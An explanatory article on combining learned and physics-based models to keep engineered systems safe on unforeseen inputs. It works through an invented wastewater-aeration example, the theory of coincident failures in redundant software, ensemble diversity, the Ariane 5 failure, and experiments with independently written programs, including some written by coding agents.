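# Algorithm fusion for safety under unknown unknowns in data-driven engineering systems

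## What algorithm fusion is and which failures it is meant to prevent

Algorithm fusion combines the outputs of different models into one decision, to keep an engineered system safe on inputs that none of the models was designed for. The combined models, called member models, are usually a learned model fit to data, such as a neural network, and a physics-based model derived from physical or engineering knowledge. The term comes from Nina Kshetry and Lav Varshney, who proposed the method in *Safety in the Face of Unknown Unknowns* (2019), a five-page conference paper that uses wastewater treatment plants as its example. Software engineers have been asking a similar question since the 1970s, which is whether using several different programs for the same job protects a system against faults in any one of them.

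An unknown unknown is a condition that a system meets in operation but that nobody listed, trained for or tested. The COVID-19 lockdowns were probably one for most sewage treatment plants. Pengxiao Zhou's doctoral thesis (2023) includes four papers, two of which are about the lockdowns. One covers their effects on Canadian municipal sewage, and the other covers forecasting the flow into a treatment plant with a model that keeps learning.

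### An invented plant

A smaller case, with figures invented for illustration, is easier to calculate with. A town's wastewater works treats sewage in a tank where bacteria consume organic matter and turn ammonium into nitrate. Both processes use oxygen, which blowers supply as air. The blowers deliver 80 kg of oxygen an hour at the low stage and 240 kg at the high stage. If the bacteria get too little air, they stall and the works releases ammonium, which is toxic to fish, into the river. Running the high stage all the time would avoid that, but aeration is already the largest use of electricity in most plants of this type.

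Every 15 minutes sensors report the flow, the concentration of ammonium nitrogen and the concentration of organic matter. Two models read these same sensors. The learned model is a classifier, fitted to past records, that chooses the low or the high stage, and it chooses rightly in 99 intervals out of 100. The physics-based model is a mass balance, which adds up the oxygen that the incoming material will use:

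D = Q × (0.5 C + 4.57 N)

Here D is the oxygen demand in kilograms an hour, Q is the flow in cubic metres an hour, C is the concentration of organic matter (measured as the oxygen needed to oxidise it fully), and N is the concentration of ammonium nitrogen. Both concentrations are in kilograms per cubic metre. The factor 4.57 comes from the chemistry of turning ammonium into nitrate. The factor 0.5 is a rough allowance for the share of organic matter that the bacteria burn instead of building into new cells. That share varies, so the mass balance picks the wrong stage in 5 intervals out of 100.

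On a normal night Q is 200, C is 0.4 and N is 0.020, which gives a demand of 58 kg an hour, and the low stage can meet it. One night, a food factory that is on no list of dischargers empties a tank of sugary rinse water into the sewer. The water flows at 200 cubic metres an hour for four hours and contains 1 kg of organic matter per cubic metre and no ammonium. At the works, the flow doubles to 400, the organic matter rises to 0.7 and the ammonium halves to 0.010. The mass balance now gives a demand of 158 kg an hour, about twice what the low stage can deliver.

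The learned model chooses the low stage. In the town's ordinary sewage, organic matter and ammonium rise and fall together at a ratio of 20 to 1, so either reading could distinguish a heavy load from a light one. The fitting procedure put nearly all the weight on ammonium, and no one could have detected this mistake from the records.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Some of the learned model's errors on ordinary days have a different origin. Suppose that at an ammonium reading of 25 mg per litre, the low stage turned out to be enough about half the time. More records from the same sensors would not change those odds. This is aleatoric uncertainty, or ordinary randomness. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or understanding could reduce it. The factory's rinse water is an example, because there are no records of it, and a few records or a conversation with the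 factory's manager would settle the matter. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) also distinguishes the reducible part of the total uncertainty from the irreducible part. According to *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025), aleatoric uncertainty is high where training points are dense and conflict with one another, and epistemic uncertainty is high where they are few.

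Kshetry and Varshney's abstract treats "epistemic uncertainty" and "unknown unknowns" as the same thing. They overlap, but an engineer needs to distinguish them. If the staff know that nobody has ever run the plant below 5 °C, their uncertainty is epistemic but not an unknown unknown, and they can plan a trial. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a self-driving car trained in San Francisco and sent to Boston in winter. If its engineers plan for Boston, they can deal with snow fairly easily. But they cannot list every such change in advance, and the factory's tank is one of the changes missing from the list.

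### Why average accuracy does not measure safety

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defines safety in a way that fits this problem, as "the reduction or minimization of risk and uncertainty of harmful events". Kush Varshney, a machine-learning researcher at IBM (not the co-author of the 2019 paper), took this definition from general safety engineering. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if the loss exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected loss when the probabilities are known, and uncertainty is what remains when they are unknown or only partly known. Varshney keeps risk and uncertainty separate, though he notes that some decision theorists think probabilities can express all uncertainty.

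Machine learning in its standard form aims only at risk. Write h for the model, x for an input, y for the right answer and L for the loss, a number that grows with the error. Training looks for the h with the smallest average loss over m recorded examples,

(1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)],

in the expectation that this average comes close to the true expected loss in operation. If L is 1 for a wrong stage and 0 for a right one, the average loss is simply the error rate.

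Varshney lists several ways in which this average fails to capture safety. The examples may come from a different distribution than the inputs in operation, and the difference may be unknowable, which rules out the usual statistical corrections. Even if the distribution is right, the examples may leave large parts of the input space empty, and there the model's answer depends on its inductive bias, the shape of function its designers chose. A system is used on a finite number of cases, so a good expected value does not ensure good results for a user who makes only a few predictions. L also usually measures distance from the right answer without accounting for who gets hurt.

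In the invented plant, missing the factory's discharge barely changes the learned model's average accuracy. A year has 35,040 intervals of 15 minutes, and if the model is wrong in 350 of them, its accuracy is 99.00%. If it is also wrong in all 16 intervals of the discharge, its accuracy is 98.96%. The fish die, but nobody reading a monthly report would notice the difference in accuracy. Average accuracy would also mislead an engineer choosing between the two models, because the mass balance scores only 95% even though it gets the discharge right.

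Varshney thinks that minimising average loss is sufficient for very large-scale, low-stakes applications, such as choosing the top news story on a web page. But Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, point out that systems joining computation to physical processes have so many possible outcomes that training examples cannot cover them even thinly. Among other remedies, they suggest a counterpart to the engineer's safety margin. If θ stands for whatever is unknown about the conditions of use, the method chooses the model that minimises the worst-case gap, over θ, between its loss and the best attainable loss. This is a sensible precaution against changes that someone can describe, but people have to specify the range of θ first, and they will leave out conditions they don't know about, such as a food factory they have never heard of.

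### Confident where there is no data

One might hope that the learned model would at least report low confidence on the factory's discharge, so that the operators could step in. For many common models the reverse happens, and the reason is visible in one dimension. Let a be the ammonium reading in milligrams per litre, and let the learned model give the high stage the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − 25)).

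The model's decision boundary is a reading of 25, where it gives the two stages equal probability. At 20, the normal night reading, it gives the high stage a probability of 1 in 149. At 15, the lowest reading in the training records (the town drains its rain separately, so nothing dilutes the sewage), the probability is 1 in 22,000. During the discharge the reading is 10, for which the works has no records, and the probability falls to 1 in 3.3 million. The model wrongly chooses the low stage, with more confidence than it has for any reading in its training data that called for that stage.

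The formula works as designed, converting distance from the boundary into confidence. Varshney accepts this where data are dense, because the boundary then lies where the two classes overlap. Where there are no examples, inductive bias determines the boundary's position, and distance from it means very little. Rudner and Toner add two reasons why such scores are poor measures of uncertainty. Training rewards correct answers more than accurate probabilities, and the scores must sum to one over the available answers, which don't include "none of the above". A model that reads handwritten zip codes will therefore assign a digit to a squashed bug. Adding the missing answer is hard because developers have no data that represent everything it would have to include.

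Larger networks can also be overconfident far from their training data. Hein and colleagues proved this in 2019 for ReLU networks, in which each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear inside each, so a straight line leading away from the data eventually enters a region and stays there. From then on, the gap between the two highest scores grows in proportion to the distance, unless both have the same slope. The softmax, the usual way to convert scores into probabilities, turns this growing gap into a probability that approaches 1. High confidence is therefore not evidence that an input is familiar. However, the theorem concerns the limit of very large distances, which real sensors with bounded ranges never reach, so it cannot be used to predict how often a network will be overconfident on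 a moderately strange input.

This kind of overconfidence depends on the form of the model. The 2025 paper on multi-modal data describes a method in which each neighbouring training example counts as evidence for its own class with weight 0.8 × e^(−γd²), where d is its distance and γ is one over the average distance between training points. The rest of the weight goes to "any class", so confidence falls with distance, as it should. If that average distance is 10 mg per litre at the invented plant, a record at 15 gives the low stage a weight of about 0.07 for the reading of 10 and leaves 0.93 for "any class".

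Some models do better, but no one has a guarantee for unforeseen kinds of input. Rudner and Toner reviewed four families of methods in 2024 and found that they improve uncertainty estimates in most settings. The mathematical guarantees depend on assumptions that fail in practice, especially that operational data resemble the training data. Rudner and Toner warn that a model showing high confidence may still be wrong because of an unknown unknown.

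### The proposal of 2019

Kshetry and Varshney respond to this overconfidence by using engineering science to control epistemic uncertainty. Their method combines learned models with knowledge of the physical system, which places it between a purely data-driven classifier and a purely engineering rule. They call the paper conceptual. It proposes a method and gives a reason for it, but support for the method has to come largely from other work. The interest in wastewater was practical, because in 2017 Kshetry's company, Ensaras, had a US Army contract of just under $100,000. *Bayes Optimal Wastewater Classification Using Noisy Sensors* describes the contract, which was for a device that would classify wastewater at army bases with cheap, noisy sensors, using machine learning, decision theory and the principles of wastewater treatment.

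*Machine learning in wastewater treatment* (2024) lists unpredictable behaviour outside the training data as a common problem of learned models in the field, and notes that many papers recommend hybrids for that reason. Physics-based models are approximations, and *Integrating Scientific Knowledge with Machine Learning for Engineering and Environmental Systems* (2020) traces their bias to incomplete knowledge of the processes. The factor 0.5 in the mass balance is one such approximation. How much to rely on each kind of model depends on how much data there is and how much risk is tolerable. *Data-Centric Engineering* (2021) uses these two factors to describe which problems gain most from a mixture. Hybrids can be built in many ways, which differ in how far the learned part still depends on its data.

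The argument depends mainly on the physical knowledge still holding beyond the range of the data. It does for the factory's rinse water, because sugar needs oxygen wherever it comes from, even if nobody anticipated the factory. But physical knowledge has limits too. If the tank had contained a solvent that poisons the bacteria, the mass balance would have had no term for it. The calculated oxygen demand could have been that of a healthy tank, consistent with the low stage the learned model chose, while ammonium went through untreated.

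### Combining models and combining sensors

In engineering, "fusion" more commonly means combining readings from several sensors, which is also the older use of the word. *An In-Depth Look at Information Fusion Rules* collects about 32 rules for combining evidence from different sources such as sensors, each better in some conditions and worse in others. Sensor fusion can take place inside a single model, in which case there is no second model's output to compare with the first. It may not protect against even one bad sensor. Kim and Ghosh (2019) showed in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* that a linear model that fuses several sources has no guaranteed robustness to noise in one of them. They had to change the training procedure or the network's design to make a 3D object detector withstand such noise.

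At the invented plant, all the sensors worked on the night of the discharge. A second ammonium probe would have confirmed the reading of 10, and the learned model would still have been wrong. The mass balance helped because it used the same readings in a different way. But suppose the flow meter had stuck at its usual night value of 200. The mass balance would have given 79 kg an hour, which the low stage could just handle, and both models would have been wrong. The plant would need another flow meter to guard against that fault, since more models fed by the same meter would add little.

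### Outvoting, revealing and taking over

A second model can do three different jobs, and a design that is good for one may be useless for another.

Fusion can outvote one member's error, so that the combined decision is still right. Two members that disagree cannot form a majority, and obvious ways of breaking the tie work badly here. Suppose the mass balance, which is right 95 times in 100, gives the high stage a probability of 0.95, and the learned model gives it 0.0000003. The average is 0.475, below one half, so the plant runs on the low stage. A third member would break the tie, but another network trained on the same records may well give the same answer as the learned model.

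Revealing an error requires less, since the members only have to disagree. Rudner and Toner describe the same principle in ensembles, which are groups of learned models whose spread of answers serves as a measure of uncertainty. They also note that the members may all produce the same wrong answer, which looks like certainty. Disagreement also doesn't show which member is wrong. If the two models at the plant err independently on ordinary days, they will disagree in 5.9% of intervals, or between five and six times a day, and the mass balance will be the one that is wrong in about five cases out of six. An operator who learns this will soon stop responding to the alarms and will probably miss one that matters.

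The last job is to take over from the learned model. Varshney and Alemzadeh discuss this as "safe fail", in which a model that cannot give a reliable answer declines to give one and a person examines the case. When decisions must be made within milliseconds, a person has no time to do this, and they see room only for something like the dead man's switch on a train, which stops operations in a reasonable manner. Aeration is slower, so the mass balance could run the blowers by itself until an operator has found the cause. It need not be as accurate as the learned model, because its mistakes on an ordinary night would only waste some electricity or supply too little air for some minutes, and it is in charge only while the strange sewage lasts. The plant does need a signal for when to switch, and the learned model's own confidence, at 3.3 million to one, cannot be that signal.

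## How to calculate the chance that two models fail together

A second model can outvote, expose or replace a failing learned model only if it gets the same input right. Its value therefore depends mostly on how often both models fail on the same input, which is called a coincident failure. The simplest way to estimate this rate is to multiply the two models' failure rates. If each model fails on one input in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail on one input in 10,000.

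The invented plant shows how far off this can be. Suppose the town has spent a few years improving the learned model, which now picks the wrong stage on 1 in 1,000 ordinary inputs instead of 1 in 100. Novel inputs make up 1% of the total (a town with many more surprises than one factory tank a year), and on these the model is wrong half the time. Its overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599,

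or 0.599%, which is about 210 of the year's 35,040 intervals. The works now adds a second network, trained in the same way. Multiplying 0.00599 by itself gives 0.0036%, or about one interval a year in which both are wrong. The true figure is likely to be at least 70 times as high.

### The exact formula

Let A be 1 when the first model fails on an input and 0 when it is right, and let B do the same for the second model. Write E for the average over the inputs that the plant receives, with common inputs counting for more. The failure rates are then p_A = E[A] and p_B = E[B]. The product AB is 1 only when both models fail, so the chance of a coincident failure is E[AB]. The covariance of A and B is the average of (A − p_A)(B − p_B). Multiplying out the brackets gives E[AB] − p_A p_B, and so

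P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(A, B).

This assumes nothing about the models. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) states it for two programs whose behaviour on every input is known. The covariance is positive if the second model fails more often than usual on the inputs where the first fails. If the two networks at the plant never fail on the same input, the chance of a coincident failure is zero. If they always fail on the same inputs, it is 0.599%, and the second network adds no protection. The chance can lie anywhere between these two values, and the failure rates alone don't determine it. Nobody can list every input on which a real model fails, so an engineer needs some theory of what the covariance is likely to be.

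### Inputs that are hard for every model

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), at NASA, developed a theory of how often programs fail together when separate teams write them to the same specification. They treated writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might produce for the job. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of those programs that fail on x, which later work calls the difficulty function. With learned models, each training run is a draw, because changing the starting weights or the sample of training records produces a different network.

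Littlewood and colleagues give a small example with four possible programs and five possible inputs. Three of the four programs fail on the hardest input. The chances that a team writes each of those three are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, so θ, the chance that the team's program fails on that input, is 0.7.

Now draw two models separately. On a given input x, neither draw affects the other, so both models fail with probability θ(x)². The chance of a coincident failure on a random input is the average of this over all inputs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, which gives

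P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the failure rate of a single model, so the first term is the chance that two models would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. In the example with four programs, a single program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, a pair would fail together on 0.0034% of inputs, but the correct figure is 0.37%.

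Teams that never speak to each other will therefore still produce programs that fail together. Eckhardt and Lee explain this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, not the 0.25 expected if they were independent. When the first coin lands tails, the second condition is more likely to hold, so the other coin is more likely to land tails too. In the same way, one model's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes the other model more likely to fail.

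At the plant, θ is 0.001 on ordinary inputs and 0.5 on novel ones. Two learned models fail together on

0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025,

or 0.25% of inputs. That is 88 intervals a year instead of one, and nearly all of them are novel. Once the first network has failed, there is an 83% chance that the input is novel, and the second network fails with probability 42%, compared with its usual 0.6%.

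Programs that rarely fail can still fail together more often than independence predicts, because the variance of θ depends on how unevenly difficulty is spread across inputs. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so they assumed a distribution they thought reasonable. In it, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and each of the rest causes between 1% and 10% of programs to fail. A majority vote among five such programs fails about 100 times less often than one program, whereas independence predicts more than 100,000 times less often. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, instead of the five needed if failures were independent. Adding programs still helps in this case, but on inputs where more than half of all programs fail, it makes a wrong majority more likely.

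The theory also underestimates the chance that learned models fail together, because two networks trained on the same records are not independent draws. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, analysed a similar case, in which two programs are debugged with the same set of tests. Let ξ(x, T) be the chance that a program fails on x after debugging with test set T. The chance that both programs fail on x is the average of ξ² over the possible test sets, which equals the square of the average of ξ plus the variance of ξ across test sets. This variance adds to Var(θ).

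Popov and Littlewood think their method applies to anything two versions have in common. Shared training records are an obvious candidate, though the paper does not discuss them. In an extreme case at the plant, for any given novel input, half of all possible sets of records mislead every network trained on them, and the other half mislead none. θ is still 0.5, but two networks with the same records fail together on half of the novel inputs instead of a quarter. The pair fails on 0.50% of all inputs, hardly better than one network's 0.599%.

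A rough upper limit for separate draws needs less information. Since θ(x)² is never more than θ(x) times the highest value of θ, the pair's failure rate is at most that highest value times the failure rate of one model. For the plant, this gives 0.5 × 0.599%, or 0.30%. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, report a similar limit for software, in which the multiplier is the highest probability that any one fault is present. But with unknown unknowns, no one can guarantee that the highest θ is below 1. If it is 1, the limit equals the failure rate of a single model, and an engineer can claim no benefit from the second.

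### Two methods with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to models built by different methods. Method A has the difficulty function θ_A and method B has θ_B. On a given input both models fail with probability θ_A(x) θ_B(x), and averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

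This covariance can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In 2001 Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system.

Two models built with different methods, A and B, fail together no more often than the average of a pair built only with A and a pair built only with B. This is because the square of θ_A − θ_B is never negative, so 2E[θ_A θ_B] is at most E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²].

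Suppose the plant's mass balance still fails on 5% of ordinary inputs, and that it fails on 10% of novel ones, for instance when a solvent poisons the bacteria. Its overall failure rate is 5.05%, about eight times that of the learned model. But the two together fail on only

0.99 × 0.001 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.00055,

or 0.055% of inputs. The table compares this with pairs of a single kind, again with invented figures and separate draws.

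| Pair | Predicted by independence | Fail together | Intervals a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two learned models | 0.0036% | 0.250% | 88 |
| Two physics-based models | 0.255% | 0.258% | 90 |
| One of each | 0.030% | 0.055% | 19 |

The learned models fail together almost only on novel inputs, and the physics-based models almost only on ordinary ones, so the two same-type pairs do about equally badly and the mixed pair does much better. Assuming independence gives nearly the right answer for the two physics-based models, even though they fail often, because the difficulty of inputs hardly varies for them. It would take five learned models to match the mixed pair, counting a failure only when all five fail on the same input.

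Even the two models in the mixed pair fail together almost twice as often as independence predicts, because novel inputs are harder for both. *Design Diversity* discusses a reactor protection system with one channel that uses temperature and another that uses pressure. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that even these channels' failures will probably be positively correlated, and that nobody should claim independence without evidence.

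### How much depends on the numbers

The works can measure the mass balance's failure rate on ordinary inputs fairly well, but raising that rate from 5% to 33% would only raise coincident failures from 0.055% to 0.083%. The failure rate on novel inputs matters a great deal, and there are no data for it. If it were 49% instead of 10%, the mixed pair would be no better than two learned models. The case for the mass balance therefore depends on arguing that its physics still holds for unfamiliar sewage, and its score on past records can't replace that argument.

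A very different partner may also be too weak. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a pair built by two very different methods can fail together more often than a pair built by the better method alone. For example, a crude rule that is wrong on 90% of ordinary inputs and 50% of novel ones has a negative covariance with the learned model, but the two fail together on 0.34% of inputs, compared with 0.25% for two learned models. An engineer should minimise coincident failures, and a low covariance is useful only to the extent that it reduces them.

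The calculation also assumes that failures are independent within the ordinary inputs and within the novel ones. Littlewood and colleagues expect inputs of one class to cause similar difficulties for both designs, so a calculation like this usually gives a lower limit on the chance that both fail. In the worst case for the mixed pair, the two models' failures overlap as much as possible, and both fail on 0.1% of ordinary inputs and 10% of novel ones, or 0.199% of all inputs. This is still below the 0.250% calculated for two learned models, which is probably too low.

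### When only one model is right

All these figures are the share of inputs on which both models are wrong. In a protection system where either channel can shut down a reactor, that is the rate at which the system fails to act. But the blowers need a single decision, so the plant would achieve 0.055% only if it always picked the right model when the two disagreed. If it always followed the learned model, it would still fail on 0.599% of inputs, the same rate as with the learned model alone.

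The two models now disagree on 5.5% of inputs. The mass balance is wrong in 98% of the disagreements on ordinary inputs, and the learned model is wrong in 90% of those on novel inputs. Picking the right model is hard because the choice depends on whether the input is novel, which can't be determined from the two answers.

### Averaging numerical outputs

When the models produce numbers, a simple way to avoid choosing is to average them. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994), derived an exact formula for what this achieves. Let f₁, …, f_m be the members' outputs for one input, f̄ their average and y the true value. Then

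(f̄ − y)² = average of (f_i − y)² − average of (f_i − f̄)².

The squared error of the average prediction f̄ equals the average squared error of the members' predictions f_i minus their spread, which is the average of (f_i − f̄)². This follows from writing each member's error f_i − y, where y is the true value, as (f_i − f̄) + (f̄ − y), then squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross term vanishes because the deviations from an average sum to zero. Since the spread can't be negative, the squared error of the average prediction is never larger than the members' average squared error.

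Suppose the plant has a learned model that predicts the oxygen demand instead of a stage, using the mass of ammonium arriving each hour. During the factory's discharge that mass is the same as on a normal night, so the model predicts the usual 58 kg an hour. The mass balance gives 158, and the true demand is 150. The squared errors are 8,464 and 64, with an average of 4,264. The average prediction is 108, and each model is 50 away from it, so the spread is 2,500. Subtracting the spread from the average squared error gives 1,764, which is the square of 42, the error of the average prediction. That prediction is high enough to require the high blower stage, so averaging protected the plant from the learned model's error, but the mass balance alone was much closer to the true demand.

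If a second learned model that predicts 54 replaces the mass balance, the average is 56, the spread is only 4, and the squared error falls from 8,840 to 8,836. The spread is small because both models make nearly the same mistake. Krogh and Vedelsby note that the members of a strongly biased ensemble agree even on inputs outside the training data.

Engineers can calculate the spread without knowing the true value. The left side of the formula is a square, so the average squared error is at least as large as the spread. A spread of 2,500 therefore means that at least one model is wrong by 50 kg an hour or more. A spread of 4 means only that at least one is wrong by 2 or more, when in fact both are wrong by more than 90. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks on 200 examples of a square wave and found that the networks mostly disagreed where their errors were large, though not always. A function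 of one variable is a very easy test, and the training examples covered the test range.

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, explain more generally what spread can and can't remove. Apart from random noise in the true values, they divide the expected loss of a combined model as follows:

expected loss = average bias + average variance − diversity.

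A method's central prediction is taken over all possible training sets. Bias is the loss of that prediction, and variance measures how far individual models scatter around it. "Diversity" here means the expected spread in the members' outputs, whether or not any model has failed. If all members come from the same method, they have the same central prediction, and the spread can't exceed the variance. Averaging more of them can reduce the scatter but doesn't change the bias. Members from different methods may have different biases, and the spread then includes the distance between them, which is where the 2,500 came from.

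Greater diversity can come from worse members, so it does not always improve an ensemble. Wood and colleagues compared ensembles of small and larger networks on handwritten digits. The small networks had much more diversity, but the larger ones had so much less bias and variance that their ensemble did better.

The formula covers several kinds of loss, provided that the rule for combining the models' predictions suits the loss. For cross-entropy, a common loss for predicted probabilities, that rule is a normalised geometric mean instead of the ordinary average. The formula does not cover the simplest loss for a classifier, which is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one. Wood and colleagues prove that, for this loss, the benefit of combining always depends on the true answer, whatever the combination rule, and can be negative.

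One example is a majority vote among two learned models and the mass balance. On an ordinary night when only the mass balance is wrong, the members' average error rate is one third and the majority is right. On the night of the discharge, both learned models are wrong, so the average error rate is two thirds and the majority is wrong. The vote is two to one against the mass balance on both nights.

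## What experiments show about independently built models

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket swerved off its flight path about 37 seconds into its launch sequence, broke up and exploded. It carried two inertial reference systems, which work out a rocket's attitude and movement from gyroscopes and accelerometers. One was active, and the other was a backup running in parallel on identical hardware and software. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the backup shut down first, and the active unit shut down one data cycle (72 milliseconds) later for the same reason.

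Both units were running a routine from Ariane 4 that aligns the sensors before lift-off and serves no purpose in flight. The routine converts a number that depends on horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the conversion failed. The specification required a unit to stop its processor after any such error. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

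The designers had added the backup to guard against random hardware faults. A second copy works well against those but adds no protection against a software error. The inquiry board points out that the error switched off two healthy units.

Different software in the backup might not have saved the rocket either. The engineers had found seven variables whose conversion could fail. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, because they believed those three had a physical limit or a large safety margin. The project partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' requirements. The European Space Agency's press release, *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996), quotes the board as blaming "specification and design errors in the software". A second team would have worked from the same requirements and might have made the same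 judgement about this variable.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, all the programs run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. In the 1980s, many of its supporters assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

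In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program that reads radar reflections and determines whether to launch an interceptor missile. The result depends on 15 conditions, such as whether a set of reflections fits inside a circle of a given radius. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each student got 15 worked examples for debugging, and each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all the programs. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of the 241 output values differed from those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

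The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on 9,656 inputs (just under 1%), and the average was about 700 (0.07%). *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a post on the blog Shape of Code, calculates from these failure counts that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on about 127 inputs. In the experiment, two or more failed on 1,255 inputs. Exactly two failed on 551 of these and three or more on the other 704, including two inputs on which eight failed. The total was 100 standard deviations above the prediction, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

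One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program failed on all of them. Another Virginia program failed on 71 inputs, and two Irvine programs failed on all 71. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so students having the same teachers can't be the main explanation.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle at one of them is zero, and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Two programs with this fault failed on 231 and 37 inputs, and the 37 were all among the 231. The unshared faults were more like slips, such as a wrong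 array index that caused 1,297 failures in one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch slips more easily than misconceptions, so that the faults left in finished programs are disproportionately shared.

Voting still reduced failures substantially. In their later *Reply*, Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one of these programs and 0.00004 for a majority vote among three, a reduction of about 17 times. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for the vote would have been about 0.000001. Multiplying the individual failure rates would therefore have correctly shown that voting was worthwhile, but would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of 30 to 40.

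Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this application. The programs had between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of programming experience outside their studies. The random inputs were demanding because each represented an unusual event on the radar, and the experimenters estimated that a million of them correspond to about twenty years of use. But the specification covered all of these inputs.

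### Whether a better process restores independence

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to invent N-version programming, objected that the students had followed a casual process. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote his conjecture that a rigorous process, with strict rules for keeping teams apart and answering their questions, would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. His evidence came from a UCLA project in which six teams of two wrote flight-control software in six programming languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, including only one identical pair.

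Knight and Leveson reply that counting identical faults is not enough, because a vote fails when a majority of the programs fail on the same input, even if their faults differ. In their own experiment, seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code had produced coincident failures. They found no failure rates and no test of independence in the UCLA papers. They also argue that the 64-page UCLA specification fixed so many algorithms and intermediate values that the teams had little room to differ. After one critic objected that they had voted on all 241 outputs as a block, they repeated the vote on each output separately and got identical results.

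After acceptance, testing found five more faults in the UCLA programs, two of them identical. This sample is too small to prove anything, but it fits the idea that testing is more likely to miss shared faults than others. Shimeall and Leveson came to a similar view after studying eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

The best evidence against Avizienis comes from a project led by NASA. Four universities wrote 20 programs using a method that Knight and Leveson describe as closely related to UCLA's. A group that included one of Avizienis's former students ran the programs on 921,000 inputs. A single program failed at an average rate of 0.006, a majority of three failed at 0.0002, and the group rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. However, these programs were on average about nine times less reliable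 than the students' programs of 1986, so a defender of Avizienis could still argue that the process was not rigorous enough. Settling this would require applying both processes to the same job and comparing the coincident failures, and Knight and Leveson knew of no such data. Until such data exist, the claim that good practice has made two versions independent is a conjecture.

### Forty-eight programs from coding agents

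The cost of writing a program several times has always limited such experiments. Coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code, have made it cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) used them to repeat the work of Knight and Leveson. The researchers gave the original specification verbatim to five agent systems that ran 23 models between them. Each combination of system and model had to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests (18 in Python, 17 in Rust and 13 in Pascal). Only four of the rejected attempts gave wrong answers, and the rest delivered no program or crashed at once.

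In a million tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. If the programs failed independently, 115 inputs would be expected to cause coincident failures, but Ron and colleagues observed 429. That ratio of 3.7 is lower than the tenfold excess of 1986, but one program that failed on 10,469 inputs inflates the prediction. It would often fail on the same inputs as other programs by chance, which accounts for about 85 of the 115. The excess was much larger within each of the three languages. Each had 419 inputs that caused coincident failures, compared with predictions of 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal.

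The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. This is possible only if 16 programs share one set of failures, which gives 120 pairs, and two others share a different set, which gives the last pair. In a vote, those 16 programs are no more useful than one. Using different languages or agents did not reliably prevent identical failures, since 81 of the identical pairs were in different languages and 87 came from different agents.

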